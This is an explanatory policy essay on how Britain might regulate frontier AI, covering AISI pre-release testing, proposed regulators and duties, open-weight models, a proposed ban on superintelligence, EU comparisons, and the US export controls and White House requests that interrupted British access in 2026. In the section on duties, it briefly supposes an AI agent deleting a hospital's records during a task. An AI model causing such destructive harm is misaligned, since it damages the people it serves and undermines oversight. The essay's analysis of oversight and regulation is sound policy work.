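AISI's own accident in July provides a further argument. If the institute had also enforced containment rules, it would have had to investigate itself.

In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute identified a problem with separating testing from regulation. AISI has built world-class technical capacity but has no connection to regulatory action, so Britain can identify a risk without being able to prevent it, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). A new regulator without AISI's staff could have the power to stop a model but lack the expertise to decide whether it should.

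One solution is for AISI to test models and the regulator to act on the results. The Tony Blair Institute wanted AISI to have a mandate to share relevant information with existing regulators. But developers would then know that anything they showed AISI could be used in enforcement against them, which would weaken the trust that keeping AISI separate from the regulator is meant to protect. Parliament could reduce this problem, but not remove it, by requiring AISI to pass on only serious findings or by giving developers time to fix a fault first.

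Some also want AISI separated from ministers. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, warned the Lords in June that a future government could repurpose or close AISI overnight. He had proposed a bill to make it an independent statutory body, but the bill was not drawn in the ballot for parliamentary time. The Tony Blair Institute made a similar recommendation, pointing out that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had been less effective because it never received its promised independence. AISI has since moved into the Cabinet Office, which puts it closer to ministers than either proposal would.

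Oversight also needs to be independent of AI companies. In her September letter, Onwurah called it a clear conflict of interest that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. A new regulator would recruit from the same small group of people, so it would need strict rules on outside jobs.

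AISI already has to balance these interests. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) wrote in October that it was in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew stronger.

### A new regulator or existing ones?

The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when it identified harm. For example, the regulator might require a developer to fix a particular jailbreak before launch. This comes close to a licence, because a company could not lawfully release its model until it met the conditions.

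The Tony Blair Institute wanted more money, powers and expertise for Britain's existing regulators, and a narrow bill placing risk-management and reporting duties on well-resourced frontier developers. Ministers and expert bodies would settle technical details, such as thresholds and the terms of access to models, so that Parliament would not have to pass a new Act whenever the technology changed. The institute accepted that Britain might eventually need a frontier AI regulator, but its contributors disagreed about when.

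Its September 2024 paper argued that restrictive rules were not yet justified because frontier models then posed limited cyber and biological risks. AISI's results on GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5 undermine that argument for light duties, but not the argument for starting with a few large companies.

Lord Holmes wants a law that covers all AI. His AI (Regulation) Bill, a private member's bill first introduced in 2023, would create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and find gaps between them. On 4 June 2026 he opened a short Lords debate on the case for such a law (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2026). He spoke of young people whose job applications AI rejects without their knowledge, and called for principles in law and "AI responsible officers" in companies.

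Holmes's examples involve ordinary products, many of them much simpler than a frontier model. A law based on them could help a rejected job applicant without giving AISI any new models to test. The committee's main concern is the testing of frontier models, although it also wants a framework of digital rights.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights agrees with Holmes on scope but wants stronger enforcement. Its chair, Alex Sobel, called for a single regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement" in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The committee made 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for both developers and the businesses that use their systems, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026).

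| Proposal | Who would enforce it | What developers would have to do | Which AI it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business committee | Government decides acceptable risk; AISI remains a technical body | Prevent harm, and meet specific duties on access, evidence and incidents | Mainly frontier models |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | A new, dedicated regulator | Give access for testing and meet conditions for release | AI models, through their developers |
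| Tony Blair Institute | Existing regulators, perhaps a new one later | Manage risks and report on them | Frontier models from well-resourced companies |
| Lord Holmes | Existing regulators, coordinated by an AI Authority | Follow principles set in law | All AI |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | A single AI regulator | Carry out due diligence | All AI, across the supply chain |

Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, opposed a single regulator in the June debate. He wanted a short law requiring existing regulators to apply a set of principles, and warned against repeating the Online Safety Act, which took years to pass. A short law would be quicker, but Harper's version would still leave no regulator responsible for examining frontier models before release.

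Baroness Harding preferred to take more time, starting with a commission like the one Mary Warnock led on human fertilisation and embryology in the 1980s, then a Green Paper and a White Paper. That could produce a more durable law, but AISI's measurements suggest that the models would change several times before the commission finished.

### A duty to test or a duty to prevent harm?

The business committee thinks that no single kind of law is enough. It suggests that Britain may need five approaches together:

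- targeted laws for known risks
- a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights, with protections and remedies
- criminal penalties for using models to cause harm
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

The main choice is between specific duties, such as submitting a model for testing, and a general duty to prevent harm. Suppose a developer submits a model to AISI, which finds no serious hacking risk. Six months later, an agent running on the model deletes a hospital's records, a failure nobody had tested for. The developer would have met a duty to submit the model, but under a duty to prevent harm, a regulator could still ask whether it had taken reasonable steps to foresee and prevent the deletion.

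British workplace law already combines a general duty on employers to protect staff, so far as is reasonably practicable, with detailed rules on particular dangers such as asbestos.

A general duty goes out of date more slowly than a list of tests, and a developer remains responsible under it even after a good test result. But it is harder to enforce before any harm has occurred, because the regulator would have to show that the developer's precautions were inadequate, using a standard that no court had yet interpreted. A duty to submit models for testing would be easier to enforce, since refusing to provide one would be a clear breach. The committee is therefore right to want both duties, although each adds to the cost of complying.

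### Most developers are abroad

Parliament can attach conditions to doing business in Britain, even for developers based abroad. A regulator could require a foreign company to submit its model before selling it to British customers.

Lord Black of Brentwood told peers in June that big technology companies do not flee from proportionate rules. His example was Google, which had just announced that it would give publishers around the world more control over how it used their work, after the Competition and Markets Authority imposed binding requirements on its search business. Black chairs the News Media Association, which had campaigned on the issue. What Google conceded was less sensitive than an unreleased model, but a British regulator had still changed an American company's conduct well beyond Britain.

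Conditions on sale work best for requiring model access, safety evidence and incident reports, which a company can provide from abroad. Controls on training and internal use are much harder to enforce, because British inspectors have no right to enter a laboratory in San Francisco. A regulator could ask for records and block the model's sale in Britain if the company did not supply them, but it could do nothing about a prototype that the company never planned to sell.

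A foreign government can also overrule a company's agreement with Britain. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before releasing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone until 1 July. A University of Surrey paper on the episode recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other rather than rely on commercial contracts.

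This is one reason the committee wants a convention. When it published its report, it also asked for evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure one. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports using the presidency to promote global guardrails, but warns that Britain needs the support of the United States and China.

### Open-weight models

Most of these proposals work badly for open-weight models. Once the model is released, its developer cannot recall copies or monitor how other people run them, and anyone who downloads it can try to remove its safeguards. Only duties that apply before release can do much, and they depend on the developer having a reason to obey British law. A Chinese company that gives its model away may not have one.

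British law can more easily reach people and businesses that use the model in the UK. It could punish criminals who misuse the model, which is one of the committee's five approaches, or restrict what hospitals and power companies may install. Neither measure would stop an attacker abroad. Rules on users also shift responsibility away from the developer, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights criticises existing law for doing this.

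In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute found that the open release of AI models had so far benefited research and innovation, and it wanted strong evidence before Parliament limited it. The evidence for a limit has grown since then, as leading open models are now only months behind closed ones in AISI's cyber tests. But if a restriction bound only British developers, the UK would lose the benefits of open release at home while similar models remained available from abroad.

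Incident reporting works better than the other proposals for open-weight models, because a hospital that uses one can report what went wrong even if the developer never does. The government can then warn others. This limits the damage but doesn't prevent the first incident.

### Banning superintelligence

Sobel went further than either committee with his Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which he introduced in September. ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of extinction from AI, drafted it. The bill would ban the development of AI that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading human authorities, and would place limits on developing precursors to such systems. Pinsent Masons notes that offenders could face large fines or prison. The bill would also require ministers to seek a worldwide ban.

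The government declined to support the bill, as Figueiredo reported, and private members' bills seldom become law without government support. In the UK, the ban would matter most to Google DeepMind, which is based in London. It would not bind laboratories in California or China, so the duty to seek an international agreement is more important than the ban itself. The bill would also need a reliable way to recognise a precursor, which the science of testing does not yet provide.

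### How the proposals compare with EU law

Much of what the committee wants already exists in the EU in some form. Its proposals differ most from the EU's approach in who decides what level of risk is acceptable and in what happens before a model goes on sale.

| Purpose | Closest EU rule | The British proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Setting acceptable risk | Developers write their own criteria, and the AI Office can object | Go further: government would decide |
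| Seeing the model | The Commission can demand access but does not routinely test before release | Similar power; further if testing became routine |
| Verifying claims | The Code expects independent evaluators, with exceptions, and a report by release | Similar, but stricter if a developer had to wait for the result |
| Controlling internal use | Testing is largely exempt, and lawyers dispute the limits | Go further |
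| Stopping a release | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but launch needs no approval | The committee's power to halt is similar; the Ada Lovelace Institute's release conditions go further |
| Remedy afterwards | Developers report serious incidents, and whistleblowers have a secure channel; other laws cover compensation | Similar on incidents; further if reports covered warning signs |

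The human rights committee's proposal is closer to the AI Act as a whole, since both cover everyday uses of AI as well as frontier models. The committee also wants to ban AI that infers people's emotions, which the EU already prohibits in workplaces and schools, with some exceptions. Sobel's bill has no EU equivalent, because the Act bans particular uses of AI but does not ban AI for reaching a given level of ability.

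### How government and industry have responded

Governments normally reply to a select committee within two months, so a formal answer to *Guardrails for growth* is due by mid-January 2027. Before the report, the government held that existing regulators should do most of the regulating of AI. In an answer of 28 April, Narayan wrote that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In the Lords in June, ministers were still defending the sector regulators, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

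Burnham moved closer to the committee on 30 November, when MPs questioned him about AI. He set out four principles:

1. People must stay in control of AI at every level, and be able to tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers must be open about the risks they know of and report incidents rapidly.
3. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies.
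4. AI should be a force for good, with developers keeping powerful models in the hands of good actors and away from bad ones.

Byrne told Burnham that the principles echoed the committee's report, and they do cover control, incident reporting and verification. The fourth principle is hard to reconcile with open-weight release, since a developer that publishes a model cannot choose who uses it. Burnham presented the principles as the start of an international conversation before the G20 presidency and did not promise to put them into British law. Reynolds spoke against a British AI law six days later.

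In the June debate, Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, made the most direct business case against regulation. He said that one of the few growing sectors of the British economy did not need more rules, and that red tape would favour large companies with compliance departments over "scrappy upstarts". The Tony Blair Institute's proposal largely avoids the objection about small companies by exempting developers with few resources. Holmes's law would be more open to it because it would cover small companies too.

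Young also argued that companies have a commercial reason to take safety seriously, and cited Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to AISI for testing. Three months later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without doing so.

The developers may be less opposed than Young. Burnham said he had spoken to leading AI companies, including Anthropic, and that some in the industry gave him the impression that intervention was needed because development was accelerating without guardrails. He did not say which companies had told him this or whether they would accept a British law. A company can want global rules and still resist national ones, especially if its competitors would not have to follow them.

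## Would a binding law cost Britain its early access to new models?

Britain could lose some access under a binding law, but the evidence is indirect because no Western government has yet made developers submit frontier models for testing before release. Britain lost access to new American models twice in 2026. The US government was responsible both times, and no British law was involved.

"Access" here can mean AISI testing a model for dangers before its release, or businesses, hospitals and the public using the finished product. A developer could withhold one and still supply the other, and a law might affect the two kinds of access differently.

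### The government's argument

On 8 July, Narayan told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had obtained models for testing before release by passing a law. He said Britain had obtained them through "state capacity", by which he meant AISI's staff and skills. He wanted any new law judged by whether it would preserve an arrangement that already worked.

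Reynolds extended the argument to products on the BBC on 6 December. He said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, and that the risk was taking a legal step and finding that Britain had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). Officials have a related fear about testing, and told the Guardian that AISI could lose its early access to American tools because of a new regulator.

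As Smith points out, Britain has no frontier developer of its own. Narayan told MPs that the government was not trying to fund a frontier language model and preferred to back other kinds of AI, such as computer vision and drug discovery. The country will therefore depend on foreign models for years.

Britain also needs those models for its own defence. In October someone using OpenAI's tools found a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites, by the estimate Smith quotes. If a developer stopped selling in Britain to avoid a testing law, attackers abroad could still use its model to find such flaws, but British defenders could not. AISI would probably lose access too, because a company with no British customers would have little reason to lend engineers to a British test.

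This argument is serious but has some gaps. Narayan's point about other countries shows only that nobody had obtained models by law, and hardly anyone had tried. The European Commission's power to demand access to a model began 25 days after he spoke. It also doesn't follow that a law would end the access Britain already has.

Reynolds also conflated laws to slow AI development with laws to require testing. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reported him as saying that domestic legislation could not slow the most advanced AI. That is a reasonable answer to people who want a slowdown, such as Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, who called on the same programme for a pause in training. A duty to let AISI examine a model is much more modest. It need not delay development, and the leading companies have mostly accepted such examinations voluntarily.

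### June 2026: the product disappears

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department demanded licences for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These licences were a form of export control, which restricts the sale of sensitive technology abroad. Anthropic switched both models off until 1 July.

British customers lost access to Fable 5 after three days because of American law. Anthropic could not have kept it running, however willing it was. The fact that Britain had avoided regulating frontier AI did not affect the outcome.

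Narayan gave evidence a week after the episode. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, reminded him that the United States had delayed Britain's access to advanced models, and asked how Britain could reduce its reliance. Narayan described a "ladder of strategic leverage": securing enough of the foreign technology Britain needs, finding more than one supplier, and building British alternatives in chosen areas.

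His main example was computer chips. He had negotiated a deployment of 100,000 and approached several manufacturers. This approach is harder to apply to frontier models. There are few leading developers outside China, and nearly all of them are American, so one order from the US government could affect them all at once. Buying from both OpenAI and Anthropic protects a British hospital if one company has a technical failure, but not if the US government restricts exports.

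### September 2026: the testers are shut out

Three months later, on 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September. Trump and Burnham had met at the United Nations in New York on 22 September.

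The White House's stated reason was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A model that is good at finding software flaws could be used against American networks, so fixing those networks first makes some sense. But a senior official also told Politico that the rule existed "because they're American companies". Trump has also taken the view that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

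None of these reasons had anything to do with British regulation. AISI had no power over the companies, and they still stopped sharing.

The request also suggests that Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 may have been part of the same policy. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted that decision and the September request as separate refusals. But Politico treated the withholding of Mythos 5.1 as a sign that Anthropic was already doing what the White House wanted, and the official said the policy applied to "every new frontier model". Anthropic's own announcement said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to widen access.

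Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, so the exact order of events is uncertain. If Politico was right, though, the best-known example of a company withdrawing from voluntary testing was at least partly a case of the company following its own government. That weakens the case for a law aimed at reluctant companies. It also weakens the claim that AISI's expertise is enough to secure access, since AISI had as much expertise in September as in June.

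Britain regained early access through diplomacy. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request and that developers could again give AISI models before release. The interruption is widely said to have lasted 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, but it may have been longer. If the policy already applied when news of the Mythos 5.1 decision broke on 9 September, the interruption lasted at least 32 days.

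Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal "a big win for the UK". It was a good result for British negotiators, but they won only permission for the companies to cooperate, and there is no public sign that Washington promised not to ask again. By early December, AISI had reported that two OpenAI tools could break its hardest hacking test in five hours, so it was clearly working with recent models. The report does not show whether AISI received them before their release.

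| Event | What Britain lost | Main cause | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| June export controls | Public use of Fable 5 and partners' use of Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | 19 days |
| Mythos 5.1 | AISI's test before release | Anthropic's decision, apparently in line with White House policy | Uncertain |
| September request | AISI's early access to new OpenAI and Anthropic models | White House | 17 days between press reports |

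### Would a British law have helped?

A binding British law could not have helped in June. AISI's staff are mostly foreign persons under American law, so a developer under an export order cannot lawfully give them a restricted model, whatever British law requires. A sensible British law would excuse a developer in that position, which could otherwise be fined for obeying an American law it had no power to change.

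The September case is less clear because the White House made a request, not an order. Much depends on what would trigger the British duty. If it applied when a company put a model on sale in Britain, Anthropic would not yet have had to submit Mythos 5.1, since only American organisations could use it. A duty based on the model's abilities would have applied straight away, at least in law.

Anthropic would then have had to choose between British law and the White House. An American company has good reasons to side with the US government, which can restrict its exports and also buys AI. The simplest way to limit the legal risk in Britain would be to delay or cancel the British launch. Reynolds fears this outcome, and his argument is most convincing here, because a law could lead to Britain losing access to the product as well as the chance to test it.

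But a legal duty can also help a company that wants to cooperate. It is easier to tell the White House "we are legally obliged to do this" than to explain why a favour to the British government should come before an American request. Citing the duty might stop an informal request, or it might lead the White House to issue a formal order, as the US government had already done in June.

Negotiation could have been harder too. Trump had threatened the EU for fining Google, so he might have reacted badly to a British penalty against Anthropic. But his own AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models, and Reuters wrote that his opposition to binding requirements appeared to be shifting. Britain would risk less with a reporting duty similar to an American one than with a duty American companies faced nowhere else.

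A testing law would be most useful when a company refuses for a different reason, because it is in a hurry or does not want outsiders to see a weakness. The September episode provides little evidence of how often that happens.

### Has regulation delayed models before?

The best evidence on products comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group. The researchers collected 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They compared each model's US release date with its EU and UK release dates, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay.

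| Compared with the US | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta only | about 26% | about 15% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model | 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus | None |

About 93% of releases reached Britain as soon as they reached the United States. The last row matters most for Reynolds's argument, because he was worried about the most advanced models. The researchers ranked models by ability using the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that Britain had never waited for the top-ranked model. The EU had waited for one, Claude 3 Opus, but only for the web version. Developers there could build products on the model from the first day.

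The researchers found 68 delays and tentatively attributed 56 of them, or about 82%, to regulation. They attributed nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for a language. The total of 68 is roughly the sum of 11% and 7% of 375, so it probably counts a model twice if it was late in both markets.

The main regulatory barrier was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data (Figueiredo, 2026, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*). Models that handle images, sound or live video had more trouble than text-only models. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, though its duties on general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months covered by their data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

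Companies seldom explain publicly why a launch is late, so the researchers often had to infer the reason. A company may blame regulation when its product is not ready, or keep quiet about a legal problem. The 375 releases also include minor models, and delaying a small research model matters less than delaying Claude or ChatGPT.

### What the delays suggest about a testing law

Smith argues against the government's cyber clause by citing the 7% figure as evidence that regulation "is already delaying British access to frontier models". The figure is correct, but it covers eight years. Delays became rarer over time, and for the first five months of 2026 the researchers found no publicly released model that had reached Britain or the EU late. The law behind most of the earlier delays also differs greatly from a duty to submit a model to AISI. A developer worried about data protection may have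 to change its training data or its product, while AISI can test the model as it is.

John Lidiard, one of the authors, drew a milder conclusion than Smith. He told Euronews that policymakers in Britain and the EU should take account of possible delays when they design rules for AI. This is sound advice, and it does not imply that they should avoid rules.

Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, yet more models were released late in the EU. The researchers think this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If they are right, companies hold models back partly because they cannot tell what the law requires. The business committee wants both a short law saying which models to submit, to whom and for how long, and a broad duty to prevent harm. If the researchers are right about the delays, the short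 law would put less access at risk, at least until regulators or courts had explained what the broad duty meant.

A law that made companies wait for test results before launching would create delays. AISI's fuller tests take several weeks, so British customers would get new models after American ones unless developers handed the models over early enough. Parliament could avoid most of this delay by requiring companies to submit models but letting them launch on schedule, though it would then give up the chance to stop a dangerous release.

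Even a short wait could matter in cyber security, where defenders are trying to fix their software before criminals find the flaws. Developers now offer some of their strongest hacking models only to selected organisations, as they did with GPT-5.5 Cyber and Claude Mythos. The statistics on public releases don't show whether a British bank or water company gets these models as early as an American one. For defenders, that may now matter more than when a model is released to the public.

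The researchers noted the June export controls and wrote that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

### What happened in places with binding rules

The EU is the obvious comparison because it has a binding law. The Commission waited months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model while AISI was already testing it, and Reynolds could fairly cite that delay.

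But there are at least two explanations. Anthropic may have been cautious about giving a model to the Commission, which would soon be able to fine it. Or it may have seen less benefit in doing so, because AISI had spent years building a specialist testing team, while the Commission had not yet decided which of its offices would examine the model. The second explanation fits Narayan's view that testing bodies gain access through skill. It also suggests that Britain could pass a binding law and keep its advantage, as long as AISI remained good at testing and the companies still found its tests useful.

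Most of the wait also came before the Commission could demand a model, so it is weak evidence of how companies act under such a power.

The companies have stayed in the European market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the Code of Practice in full, and GovAI found no late public releases in early 2026, when the duties already applied. But the EU has about 450 million people and Britain about 70 million, so a company might accept rules from the EU that it would not accept from Britain. If British rules were close to European ones, though, a developer would already have done most of the work needed to comply.

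Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, have released several new models since then, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. So a binding law on frontier AI does not automatically stop developers from releasing new models where it applies.

This is only modest evidence against Reynolds. California does not require a company to give officials a model before release, and an AI company can hardly avoid the state where its staff live and work. New York will be a better comparison, because a developer could more easily avoid it, but its law does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

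The US government has made much the same objection as Reynolds. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, it has opposed state laws on frontier AI because it fears they will discourage development. If it objects to California regulating companies based there, it may well object to Britain regulating them too.

### The replies to Reynolds

Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Legally he is right, since foreign AI companies already have to follow British data protection law. Reynolds said that proposing rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. But Britain does have companies to regulate, because the leading developers have offices and paying customers here.

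That only partly answers Reynolds, who doubted that developers would accept a law, not that Parliament could pass one. Parliament cannot make a company sell in Britain. The two men disagree about how much developers value the British market, and neither has published evidence on that. Ministers could ask developers whether they would leave if the law required what they already do voluntarily. A threat to withdraw would be worth knowing about, though a company would have an interest in exaggerating it.

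The day before Reynolds's interview, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to open their models to independent testers before release, in the words of Constantin's *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (2026). At the Doha Forum in Qatar, she warned that "released models cannot be recalled" and said that independent testing should become the norm. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that she wanted this to cover open-weight models too.

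Metreweli asked developers for a norm, while Reynolds rejected a legal duty. These positions do not directly contradict each other, because a government can want every model tested and still prefer persuasion to law. But Metreweli compared AI testing with safety checks on aircraft and medicines, and those checks are compulsory. If the comparison is sound, it supports a law more strongly than it supports her request.

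Parts of her speech also support Reynolds. She described defenders racing to patch flaws that AI had discovered, and expected "broad, complex cyber disruption" ahead. Britain would be less able to handle that if it lost the best models. Metreweli (2026) also said in *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026* that nations can withdraw by "throwing up walls around sovereign capability" even as they grow more interdependent. She did not name a country, but the American restrictions of June and September fit the description.

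She also had a point about money when she compared AISI's funding of £80 million a year with more than £2 trillion of AI spending worldwide. AISI's share is about 0.004%, or about 0.003% using the institute's own figure of £66 million. Most of the £2 trillion goes on things like chips and data centres, so AISI does not need comparable funding. Still, if Narayan is right that Britain gets models because its testers are good, paying for more good testers is the most direct way to protect that access, with or without a law.

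The government's preferred answer is an international agreement. Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on technical standards, transparency and independent verification. If the main markets all required the same tests, a developer would gain nothing by leaving Britain out. But the United States, which cut off access in 2026, would have to agree. According to Business Quarter, Burnham has kept the option of introducing protections in Britain before the talks finish. To make testing compulsory before then, he would first have to overrule his business secretary.
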